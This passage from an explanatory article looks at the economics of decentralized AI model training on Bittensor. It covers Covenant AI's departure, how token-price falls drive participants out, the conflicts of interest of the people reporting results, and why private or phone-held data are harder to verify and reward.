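That demand can change quickly. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after it described its large model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no central authority, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also claimed that Steeves had cut off the team's token income, Unchained reports. TAO fell from about \$338 to \$253 that evening, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*.

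Suppose 24 equal participants each pay \$50 an hour for computers and earn tokens worth \$60 an hour. After the same fall in price, their tokens would be worth only \$45 an hour, so some should leave. Those who stayed would split the same number of tokens among fewer people. Once three had left, the remaining 21 would each earn about \$51 an hour and have no reason to leave. A 25% fall in the token price would remove an eighth of the participants, and a further fall would remove more.

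Real participants may respond more slowly, because some own their hardware and pay only for electricity, while others keep working because they expect the price to recover. Covenant's run had a shortage of participants, so its token reward did not guarantee enough computing power, but the shortage alone does not show whether the price was the reason.

The people reporting these results also have a financial interest in them. Covenant's team earned tokens from the subnets it ran, and Steeves is a co-author of the Gauntlet paper and lead author of the report on Teutonic-I. Good news about training can raise a token's price. After Covenant left, TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site, quoted Steeves promising a model with a trillion parameters, but the next model had 8.6 billion. Pluralis also has crypto investors, according to Fortune (2025). Cruz's criticism of Covenant's entry costs comes from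 a competitor.

Organisers can also free-ride. FalconX describes a concern that companies will fund a product's development with Bittensor's tokens, then take the product elsewhere. Token holders would have paid for much of the work without keeping a share of the product.

### Why private data are harder to pay for

Token payments can keep a few dozen unreliable participants working together if the system can reject bad work and replace those who leave. Both are easier when the data are public. Any participant can then process any part of the text, so a replacement can do the same job, whereas one hospital can't replace another that has different patients.

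Public data also make cheating easier to detect. Gauntlet's validator has the text it assigned to each participant, and IOTA's validator can repeat a participant's calculations on the same input. Neither check would be possible with records that must stay inside a hospital. A validator could still test the hospital's update on shared cases, but only if the system did not use secure aggregation.

The number of phones is a further obstacle. A validator that tests five participants per round could test at most 10,000 of 10 million phones in 2,000 rounds, and an untested phone has no score on which to base its pay.
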